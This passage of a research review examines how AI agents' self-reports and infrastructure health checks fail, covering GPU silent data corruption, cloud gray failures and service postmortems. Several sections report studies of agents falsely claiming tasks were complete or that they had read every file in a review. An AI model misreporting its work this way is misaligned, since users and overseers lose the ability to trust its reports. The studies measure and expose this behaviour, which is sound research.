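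Some newer models had the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after finishing, because it kept reporting the work as unfinished. Those figures count tags that Astra put inside a wrapper the scoring program couldn't read. Under the strict rules, it scored zero at every stage, so an automatic monitor could have rejected reports that were mostly correct.

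The researchers also wrote 12 scripted tasks in which they could change one part of the situation without changing how much of the task was done. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. When the agent has completed only the first of two steps, the correct report is "partly done". Across nine models, 6.2% of responses at this stage falsely reported completion. The researchers then removed the tool needed for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. The rate of false completion reports rose to 64.4%, although the second step was still unfinished.

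This result is relevant to faults because a fault can also take away a tool. But the test both removed the tool and told the model that another system would finish the job, so the model might reasonably have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do. In a follow-up on eight models, the researchers varied the two changes separately. Removing the tool made the models report more often. Some of the extra reports correctly said "partly done" and others falsely said "completed".

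In a separate test, the researchers repeated the question to six models that had wrongly reported completion, and all 820 answers again said "completed". Even after the earlier wrong tag was deleted from the conversation, no model answered correctly in more than 0.6% of cases. When a model had left out its report instead, a direct question produced the right stage 98% of the time, although in all of those cases the right answer was that the agent still needed information.

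### Claims about work the agent didn't do

An agent can also misreport how it did a task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Nothing was broken, and every commercial model tested could process each collection at once. The prompt also asked the agent to describe how it had scoped the review.

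The researchers checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed to have read everything in 53% of these incomplete reviews, didn't disclose the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

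Each collection contained between one and four planted defects, which allowed the team to measure whether a false claim of complete coverage mattered.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Saw something from every file | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 77% |
| Missed files and didn't disclose it | 42% |
| Missed files and claimed to have read them all | 58% |

An agent's claim of complete coverage was a poor guide to the quality of its review. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that claimed complete coverage, but their users had a reason to check further. Even agents that saw at least part of every file missed about a third of the defects, partly because they often read only some of the lines.

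In a second experiment, with 1,200 runs on six models, the researchers either required the agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (further copies of the model) or prohibited them from delegating. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 out of 600 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

Reviews that mentioned no gap were still more reliable with delegation. Without delegation, 534 reviews mentioned no gap, and about 276 of them (52%) were incomplete. With delegation, 588 mentioned none, and 183 of them (31%) were incomplete. The agents became less likely to admit a gap, but gaps became so much rarer that a review mentioning none was more often complete. In a system whose error rate is rising, the reverse could happen. Agents could become somewhat more likely to admit a failure while their reports of success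 became less reliable.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, because graders often can't tell a finished task from a convincing report of one. They didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Unlike those tasks, the file reviews were possible to complete, so the training may not have covered them.

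The rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers used only five collections of files, which they made large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected that model's results.

### Comparing the studies

The percentages in these studies aren't comparable, because each study checks the report against something different.

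| Study | What the researchers compared the report with | What counts as misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | The state of the environment at the end | Claiming success after a failure |
| Guo and colleagues | A problem the researchers had introduced | Not disclosing the problem |
| Wang and colleagues | The state of the environment at a chosen point | Naming the wrong stage |
| Smyth and colleagues | The log of what the agent read | Claiming or implying a complete review |

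If an agent books the right flight but falsely says it checked the baggage rules, it has misreported its work by Smyth and colleagues' definition but not by Advani's. The reverse is true of Gemini's product return, which didn't go through even though the agent accurately described what it had done and what the website had shown.

The studies all found that false reports of success are common and that their rate varies widely between models. Neither reasoning nor greater capability reliably prevents them. The reasoning model Advani tested had the highest rate, and Smyth and colleagues found no clear effect of capability within the Claude or GPT families.

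Admissions of failure are usually more reliable than claims of success. Every "fail" report in AppWorld was correct. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents were asked to build other agents, found nothing in the record to contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, and all nine unsupported reports in that comparison claimed completion. The main exception is that Astra and some other new models tend to describe finished work as unfinished. An operator who treated every report of unfinished work from these models as a fault would get many false alarms.

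The experiments don't show whether an agent that falsely reports success believes its report. In tests on simulated robots, *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found many false reports of success from models that had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success just to end the run. A better view of the environment would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

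Simulated tasks also have clear criteria for completion, which many real tasks lack. It is harder to write a program that checks whether a strategy paper is sound than one that checks whether a refund exists. Even a database check can pass runs that should fail. Advani cites a study of the original tau-bench in which 27–78% of the runs counted as successes broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check.

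Simulations can't establish how often deployed agents report false success, because researchers choose the tasks and faults, and simulated customers don't come back later to report a missing refund. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Real coding sessions contain similar false claims, but measuring their frequency requires records from actual use.

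## Field studies of faulty chips that pass their tests

Experiments can show what a fault does, but finding out how many chips are faulty requires records from working data centres. Meta, Google and ByteDance have published such records.

### How common silent data corruption is

In July 2025, Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, and the rate of random bit flips like those cosmic rays cause at about one per million.

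Google's estimate is almost the same as Meta's. Mitra and colleagues report that about 1,000 per million of the company's chips corrupt data silently, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. These are among the roughly 5,000 per million that Google has to replace during their lifetime because of manufacturing defects. The industry's target for that total is 100 to 500 per million. The figures for silent corruption are lower bounds, because Google can only count chips that some test has exposed. A platform with a low figure may have fewer defective chips, or its tests may be less thorough.

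Defective chips produce wrong results intermittently. Google's defective machine-learning accelerators had a median rate of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checked computing, or about one every 1,100 hours. If one chip in a thousand were defective, a training job on 10,000 chips would include about ten defective ones. If each made errors at the median rate, the job would produce a wrong result every four or five days.

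ByteDance has measured the rate in its own training jobs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks calculations during training and confirms any suspected error. It found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. This is close to the estimate from Google's figures, but the two aren't strictly comparable because one incident can involve many wrong results and ByteDance's system checks only a sample of some calculations.

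Silent corruption looks rarer in figures that count only the failures engineers noticed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, hardware failures occurred about every 2.8 hours, and the company attributed roughly 1.4% of them to silent corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs at the company required a procedure reserved for unexplained faults such as silent corruption. But only 3 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found caused a visible training failure, such as an invalid loss, so counts of failures may leave out most of the corruption.

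### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 ByteDance GPUs with confirmed silent corruption. Engineers found 10 of them by running real training workloads as a stress test and checking the results. The other 13 were found when they disrupted training jobs.

Even then, the symptoms looked like those of a software bug. In one job, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens between parts of the model. The program crashed several steps later because two blocks of data had different sizes, although the code at the point of the crash was correct. In another case, engineers ran the same job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six runs, at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused the spike at the same step each time, so they took the machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

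The chips' error counters and status registers gave no warning. However, a simple timing check would have caught one defective GPU, which got every 64-bit matrix multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal.

Synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations instead of real training work, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The best of them, which searches for inputs on which errors are most likely to affect the result, caught 37.5%.

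ByteDance's records also show when each fault came to light:

| Time of detection | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 25% |
| Within the first two months | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the later cases to ageing. According to the vendor's analysis, repeated heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make errors. But a GPU could have had the same defect from the start and shown it only when a job used the values that triggered it.

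Google has more direct evidence that chips deteriorate. Of the defective chips it returned to vendors for analysis, 29% failed tests they had previously passed. Some of these may have had intermittent faults that the first test missed by chance. Google also chose which chips to return, so the percentage may not apply to defective chips in general. Mitra and colleagues add that such failures usually occur long before the end of a chip's expected life, which suggests hidden manufacturing defects rather than ordinary wear.

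As a defective ByteDance GPU's error rate rises, the fault should eventually become easier to detect, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how fast the rates rose. A GPU could corrupt many checkpoints before it fails a test.

### Why faults depend on the calculation

A GPU has different circuits for different operations and number formats, so a defect in one circuit affects only the computations that use it. Zheng and colleagues tested four defective GPUs on matrix multiplication in six formats. Two gave wrong results in only one format, and the other two gave wrong results in four. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, including the one commonly used to train language models, so they would have passed a stress test limited to 16-bit matrix multiplication.

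Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single execution unit, one of the GPU's many small processors. The unit made errors only when it used its matrix circuits, and its general-purpose circuits gave the right answer for the same inputs. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output, a pattern that Tung and colleagues also found in their simulated faults.

Input values matter because they determine the electrical signals inside a circuit. If a defect holds a wire permanently at 0, any calculation that needs a 0 on that wire is still correct. Other defects delay a signal, and the result is wrong only if the inputs send a signal along the slow path and the voltage, temperature and clock speed leave it too little time to arrive. When Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs of a faulty matrix multiplication up and down, errors occurred only in certain ranges.

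No test can cover every input. There are about 18 billion billion ways to pair two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit that did two billion multiplications a second would need almost 300 years to try them all. Even then, the test would cover only one temperature and voltage.

The right inputs don't always trigger a fault either. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. If the true failure rate is 2%, a test of ten runs would have an 18% chance of exposing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 runs.

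The team then repeated the matrix multiplication that had caused the problem about 920,000 times. The correct result was a very large negative number. When the GPU was wrong, it returned a value near zero, a large positive number or infinity. An alarm for invalid numbers would have caught only the infinite results.

Longer tests do find some of these faults. Wan and colleagues describe a GPU that made errors only with certain types of data. Engineers identified the GPU after more than eight hours of stress testing. In another case, it took several days of testing to find two machines whose defective cores had been causing jobs to hang.

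### What continuous checking found

The 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded came from only 13 GPUs. Every incident could be reproduced on the GPU that caused it, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. Silent corruption in these jobs therefore came from a few persistently faulty chips, not from random events that could affect any chip.

Operators can therefore reduce corruption by removing the faulty chips. The system detected 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second, as operators took GPUs out of service. The drop is encouraging but could be partly luck, since a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

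A falling count could also mean that the system can't detect the remaining faults. At Google, detections have often declined, making the company's own tests look comprehensive, until further testing exposed many more defective chips.

Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by replaying whole training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system didn't check. They accept that they may have missed others, since some faults appear very rarely.

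The team also ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had corrupted data. Three had faults that affected matrix multiplication, three had faults in the attention calculation, one had a fault in a normalization step and one had a memory fault. The tests took hours and found only two of the eight. The team's own system detected all eight over ten training runs per machine, but these machines were easier to detect because they had already shown corruption in training.

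A faulty GPU can also pass a test that it failed earlier. The vendor's tool reported a memory fault on one GPU, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. An operator who took the passed tests as proof that the GPU was fixed would have returned a defective GPU to service.

In another case, a less certain part of ByteDance's system, which looks for statistical outliers, issued six warnings about the same GPU over a month. Offline tools couldn't reproduce any error. Lei and colleagues consider the GPU highly suspicious, but the warnings could also have been false alarms.

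### Why measured coverage differs

ByteDance's papers differ widely on what share of faulty GPUs a vendor's diagnostic catches. Wan and colleagues report 70% for a tool made by Nvidia, Zheng and colleagues report 30%, and Lei and colleagues report two out of eight, or 25%.

Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to earlier screening. ByteDance stress-tests every GPU before adding it to the training cluster, and all eight had passed. The vendor's tests therefore had to find faults that similar tests had already missed.

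Suppose a company buys a batch of GPUs that includes 100 faulty ones. Its test always catches 60 of them, has a 50% chance of catching each of another 20 and never catches the other 20. On average it finds 70, so its coverage is 70%. The company removes those 70 and puts the other 30 into service. Over the next year, ten more GPUs develop faults, in the same proportions as the original 100. The company then repeats the test.

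| How often the test catches the fault | Faulty at purchase | Caught by first test | Faulty a year later | Caught by second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Half the time | 20 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Never | 20 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **40** | **12** |

The second round of the same test catches only 12 of 40 faulty GPUs, or 30%, because the first round removed most of the faults the test was good at finding. More than half of the faults it catches a year later are new or would have been easy to catch from the start. If the test missed faults at random, with a 70% chance of catching each one, its coverage would have been 70% both times.

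Both figures can therefore be correct. The 70% applies to unscreened GPUs, and the 30% to GPUs already in service. If we ignore false alarms, a pass in this example cuts the odds of a fault by 70% for a new GPU, but by only 30% for one that has run for a year.

Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's tool sometimes gave false alarms that led ByteDance to remove healthy machines. On one occasion, running the tool also slowed training by undoing a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed constant.

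Screening may not explain the whole difference in coverage. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, because a test that caught 70% of faults would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. But Wan and colleagues don't say how many GPUs their 70% is based on or how they knew which ones were faulty. The tools and GPU models may also have differed. All three papers come from one company and share several authors, and some of the same GPUs may appear in more than one of them.

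Google's experience supports the screening explanation. When Google returns a defective chip, the vendor often repeats the manufacturing tests that the chip passed before sale, and the chip often passes again. Vendors couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of returned chips. Some of those chips may have had no defect, because Google sometimes has to return a whole group of chips when it can't tell which one is faulty.

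The way a study selects its machines can also make a test look better than it is. The 15 machines that Ma and colleagues studied had all failed their cloud provider's tests, so the tests' measured coverage on those machines would have been 100%.

### Where health signals and built-in checks work

Google's records are the best evidence that a machine's own signals can reveal faults. Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the defective machines on one widely used server platform. Each row of their table counts only machines that the methods above it had missed.

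| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share of the remaining defective machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 1,099 | 33% |
| Crashes and other health signals | 1,886 | 83% |
| Checks built into important services | 393 | – |

Health signals exposed almost half of the defective machines, and most of those that had passed both rounds of tests. The 83% is probably too high, because the total leaves out machines that Google never identified as defective. The table also includes defective chips that cause crashes without corrupting data.

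Many chips do both, however. One of Google's rules flags a processor if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes in a month occur on a single core. There must be at least five crashes, in at least three different parts of the system's code. A software bug would be more likely to crash many cores in the same part of the code. In follow-up tests, more than 70% of the cores flagged this way silently corrupted data, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest were unclear.

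Meta uses a similar method, which looks for software exceptions concentrated on particular cores, and reports that it outperforms testing by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues applied the method to ByteDance's GPUs, it caught only 17.5% of the defective ones. One possible reason is that GPUs mostly do arithmetic, where a wrong number may cause no exception, while CPUs also run the operating system, where a wrong value can easily cause a crash.

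Most failures that interrupt training come with a clear error. In three months of ByteDance jobs, Wan and colleagues counted about 39,700 failures with an error message or similar indication and 6,100 without one. Of those without one, 5,506 were jobs that had stopped responding. Clear errors help engineers who need to restart a job, but the count can't include corruption that nobody noticed.

Connections between chips also seem well protected. Lei and colleagues found no corruption caused by communication links. They think this may be because the links have several layers of checks, while the arithmetic circuits have few. A transmission is also easier to check, because the receiver can verify that the data match check bits calculated by the sender. A new calculation has no earlier copy of the answer to compare against.

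The evidence on memory is mixed. Zheng and colleagues say that error-correcting code protected the memory in their cases and that the corruption came from elsewhere. Lei and colleagues recorded a GPU saving a number during the forward pass and reading it back during the backward pass with one bit changed. Error-correcting memory should normally repair a single flipped bit, but it raised no alarm, and they suspect that the protection itself had failed. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Lei and colleagues found one memory fault among eight machines, and in samples this small a rare cause could easily appear in one study and not the other.

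## Deployed services that looked healthy to their operators

A service can fail its users even when all the chips work correctly and its response times and test scores look normal to the operator.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes gray failures at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A gray failure occurs when at least one application using a system detects that the system is unhealthy, but the observer, the part of the system that collects information about its health, does not.

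| | Users see a working system | Users see a failing system |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer sees a healthy system** | No failure, or a fault too minor to notice | Gray failure |
| **Observer sees a failing system** | Early warning or false alarm | Visible failure, which the operator can repair |

The part of a server that handles requests may get stuck while the part that sends its heartbeat keeps running. A monitor that relies on the heartbeat will then report that the server is healthy, even though no customer gets an answer.

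At Azure, a driver bug left some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) with severe network problems. Their heartbeats reached the monitor through a program on the same physical machine, so they bypassed the broken connection. Azure took no action until a customer complained. In one such case, the monitor recorded a few brief outages, but the customer had caused them by rebooting to try to fix the problem.

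Gray failures tend to get worse over time. At first the system copes with minor faults, then users start to notice problems, and finally the system breaks down and the monitor registers a failure. During the middle stage, when a warning would be most useful, the monitor still wrongly reports that the system is healthy. A typical example is a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory.

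In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned data to servers. The software kept sending data until the server crashed. After each reboot the server looked healthy again, received more data and crashed again. When a monitor finally took it out of service, the extra load pushed other servers into the same cycle. Virtual machines using the storage had recorded a rise in errors before the storage service detected a problem.

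Backup equipment can spread a gray failure to more users. Suppose a data centre has n central network switches, and answering one request requires messages to m servers, each sent through a randomly chosen switch. The probability that a request uses one particular switch at least once is:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

If a request sends messages to 20 servers, each through one of four switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses any particular switch at least once is 99.7%. A single switch that silently drops some of its messages can therefore disrupt nearly every request, even though the other three work perfectly.

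It's debatable how much these cases have in common. Some, which Huang and colleagues call extrinsic, result from poor monitoring, and a check that used the same path as customers' requests would have caught them. In the cases they call intrinsic, no single component has enough information to detect the failure. A switch that occasionally drops messages looks normal from any one neighbouring machine, and only measurements from many machines reveal the pattern.

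The operator and the users may disagree about what counts as healthy. A slow connection may be fine for email but useless for video. By the literal definition, one poorly served application is enough for a gray failure, so a service with millions of users might never be free of one. The definition is especially hard to apply to AI services, because there is no agreed point at which worse answers become a failure. Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure and don't give a count.

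### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's Claude service had problems of this kind in August and September 2025. The company's incident report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three separate bugs that made some answers worse.

| Bug | Started | What went wrong | What it affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
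| Corrupted output | 25 August | The system sometimes chose very unlikely words, such as Thai words in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4–12 September |

The routing error became much more common after 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

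A small share of bad requests can affect many users if each user makes a lot of requests. If 0.8% of requests had been sent to the wrong server at random, a user who made 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the errors weren't spread evenly, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got consistently bad service while others noticed nothing. The error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud.

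Anthropic checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent, for example, may write a faulty line, see the error message and correct it. A test of only the finished program would still pass, even though the user had to wait longer and watch the agent make the mistake.

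An error affecting 0.8% of requests would also have barely changed the average score, and many evaluations may not have used the faulty route. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which suggests that it hadn't done so before.

The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's faulty GPUs had also made fewer errors under close monitoring. A workaround at Anthropic had hidden the compiler bug since December 2024. Engineers exposed the bug when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

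Users noticed the decline, but their complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose people complain about one in 1,000 normal conversations and one in 100 bad ones. If every conversation goes normally, the operator receives 1,000 complaints per million. If 0.8% go badly, it receives 1,072, which could easily be normal variation. If 16% go badly, it receives 2,440. This matches Anthropic's account, in which the early reports didn't stand out and complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to its servers.

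Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers had less access to the bad answers than the users who received them.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users began to complain again in early March 2026. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline in quality to three product changes. The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

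| Change | In effect | What internal checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March to 10 April | The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

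Anthropic had measured the loss of quality from the change in reasoning effort and accepted it because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. It also told users about the change. A setting that suits most tasks may be wrong for difficult ones, so the company's tests and its users' complaints could both have been accurate. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

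The deletion bug is a clearer example of a service wrongly appearing healthy. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to speed up the next reply and reduce its cost. Instead, it deleted all but the latest reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

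Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because each deletion forced the system to process stored text again.

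Testing of the instruction to write shorter messages failed for a simpler reason. The tests covered too little. During its investigation, Anthropic removed the lines of Claude's standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. One evaluation among many may fall by chance, but this drop appeared in both models tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

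Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. An automated review could have caught it, but Anthropic already knew which changes to examine, and it didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

### Evidence from users' session logs

Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer, so users could look for changes themselves. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). She found that Claude had become less likely to study the code before changing it. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking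 Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) puts the fall in file reading before an edit at 70%.

A script on the user's side also looked for signs that the agent was giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar, it recorded none in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

According to the analysis, Claude's reasoning had also become 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts as bcherny, objected that the program had started hiding reasoning from users that month. The stored records would then contain less of it even if the model reasoned as much as before. This objection doesn't apply to the change in file reading, since the records still contained the tool calls. But Anthropic also released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, and it may have read files differently.

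There are other reasons to treat the analysis with caution. Claude produced it, as the GitHub user benvanik (2026) noted in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version of the same report. The January logs, from the period this user considered normal, no longer existed, so only a summary of them was available for comparison. The claimed decline in reasoning also began before any of the three changes that Anthropic later named. Either the logs reflected something else, such as the new model, or the hidden reasoning skewed the analysis.

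Individual transcripts were more informative. One user sent Anthropic five sessions, and bcherny compared them with the company's own data. The user had chosen high reasoning effort, so the lower default couldn't have caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, and had been right on the turns where it reasoned deeply.

Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how common this was, and Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list the feature among its three causes. But neither the user nor Anthropic could have found the pattern alone, because only the user knew which statements were false and only Anthropic knew how much reasoning had preceded them.

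### Healthy servers removed by mistake

Health checks can also cause harm by raising false alarms, particularly when software acts on them automatically. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the problem started late the previous evening in the DNS records that tell other computers where to find DynamoDB, an AWS database service.

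Several copies of a program kept these records up to date. Each copy checked once, before making its changes, that its plan was newer than the current one. One copy ran so slowly that its check, though correct when made, was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy deleted the old plan during routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB's main entry empty.

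AWS restored the records within three hours, but it then had a backlog of network settings to send to new servers. The company's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, use a separate system to check which servers are healthy. This system began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment they tested was sound.

The health check results alternated between healthy and unhealthy, so the system repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole zones (separate groups of data centres). Customers saw connection errors if the remaining servers couldn't handle the load. For example, if a service runs in three zones, each at 70% of its capacity, and the switch removes one, the other two would have to run at 105%.

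Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., and AWS's monitoring detected the health-check problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic switching, which returned the healthy equipment to service and stopped the errors. By then the false alarms had also caused AWS to shut down healthy servers behind other services while it was still having trouble starting replacements.

AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed checks. This would reduce the damage from false alarms, but in a real mass failure it could keep some broken servers in use.

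Customers had trouble reporting the original fault too. AWS had designed its support website to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system responded with invalid answers, so the website did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### What postmortems can show

Postmortems are strong evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. They often include dates, technical causes and internal test results that outsiders couldn't obtain. They are most believable where they embarrass the company, as when Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

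Claims that favour the company need more caution. In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that many users suspected it of doing so during the 2026 complaints. Anthropic told Axios that it had adjusted the default reasoning level but denied that limited computing capacity was the reason. The postmortems don't contradict this, but outsiders can't check it without the company's internal records.

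Readers also can't tell from postmortems what share of faults a company's checks catch. Faults that a company catches before release rarely lead to a public report, which makes its checks look worse than they are, while faults that nobody finds are also missing, which makes the checks look better. Companies also don't publish reports on many smaller incidents. AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers, and Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail.

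User complaints don't reliably show whether a system is failing, because people complain about healthy systems too. In the online discussion of Laurenzo's analysis, some developers described a severe decline, while one who gave Claude small, narrow tasks had hardly noticed a problem. After the 2026 postmortem, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who still found Claude Code barely usable. That complaint could have reflected another fault or just one person's bad week.

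Willison (2026), who writes about AI software, concluded from the postmortem that the complaints reflected real problems, but that the models themselves weren't to blame. An operator that checked only the models would have found nothing wrong, even though the product around them was failing.

Complaints may also become less useful as companies automate more work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude directly, but that in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

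### False reports in real coding sessions

Public session logs are available even when an operator doesn't publish a postmortem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for disagreements in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed unsupported cases, leaving 16,118.

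In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, it claimed that a feature, test or upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. At most 18% of the 20,574 sessions contained such a case, since some sessions may have had more than one.

The figure also can't be compared with the benchmark rates of false success, which are shares of failed or incomplete runs. Tang and colleagues didn't count all the agents' completion reports, so their results don't show what share were false.

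False reports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools and 20.36% in code editors. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks to command-line agents and to supervise editor-based ones more closely, which may explain the difference. The two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work.

Over time, episodes became less frequent, but false reports made up a growing share of them. The number of false reports could still have fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 a day while the share of false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would drop from 20 to 15 a day. The share may also have risen partly because the use of command-line tools grew in the sample. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of tool separately, the share still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

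The method seems fairly accurate for the episodes it found. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% genuine. In 100 episodes that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 chose the same type or types of problem 84% of the time. The sample is not fully representative, because it includes only developers who published their logs.

Agents rarely appeared to correct themselves. Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and in about 45 of those the agent had corrected the problem without prompting. This probably understates how often agents fix their own mistakes, because the study counted a problem only if a developer objected, and developers would usually have had no reason to object to a false claim that the agent corrected immediately.

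For the same reason, the study leaves out every false report that nobody noticed. If an agent claims that all tests passed and the developer believes it, the log contains no objection and the session looks like a success.

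## Ways to check a system without relying on its own reports

A developer who believes a false report has no reason to look for the error behind it. Checks must therefore run even when nobody suspects a problem, and they must compare the system's work with something other than its own report. That could be a second calculation of the same result, the output of the same job on different hardware, the known answer to a test question, or the state of a database after an agent has finished.

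### Checking a matrix product

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Checking a product takes much less work than calculating it. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the software picks a column of numbers, x, and compares Cx with A(Bx). If C is correct, exact arithmetic gives the same answer both ways.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty chip returns 51 instead of 50. With x = (1, 1), the check works like this:

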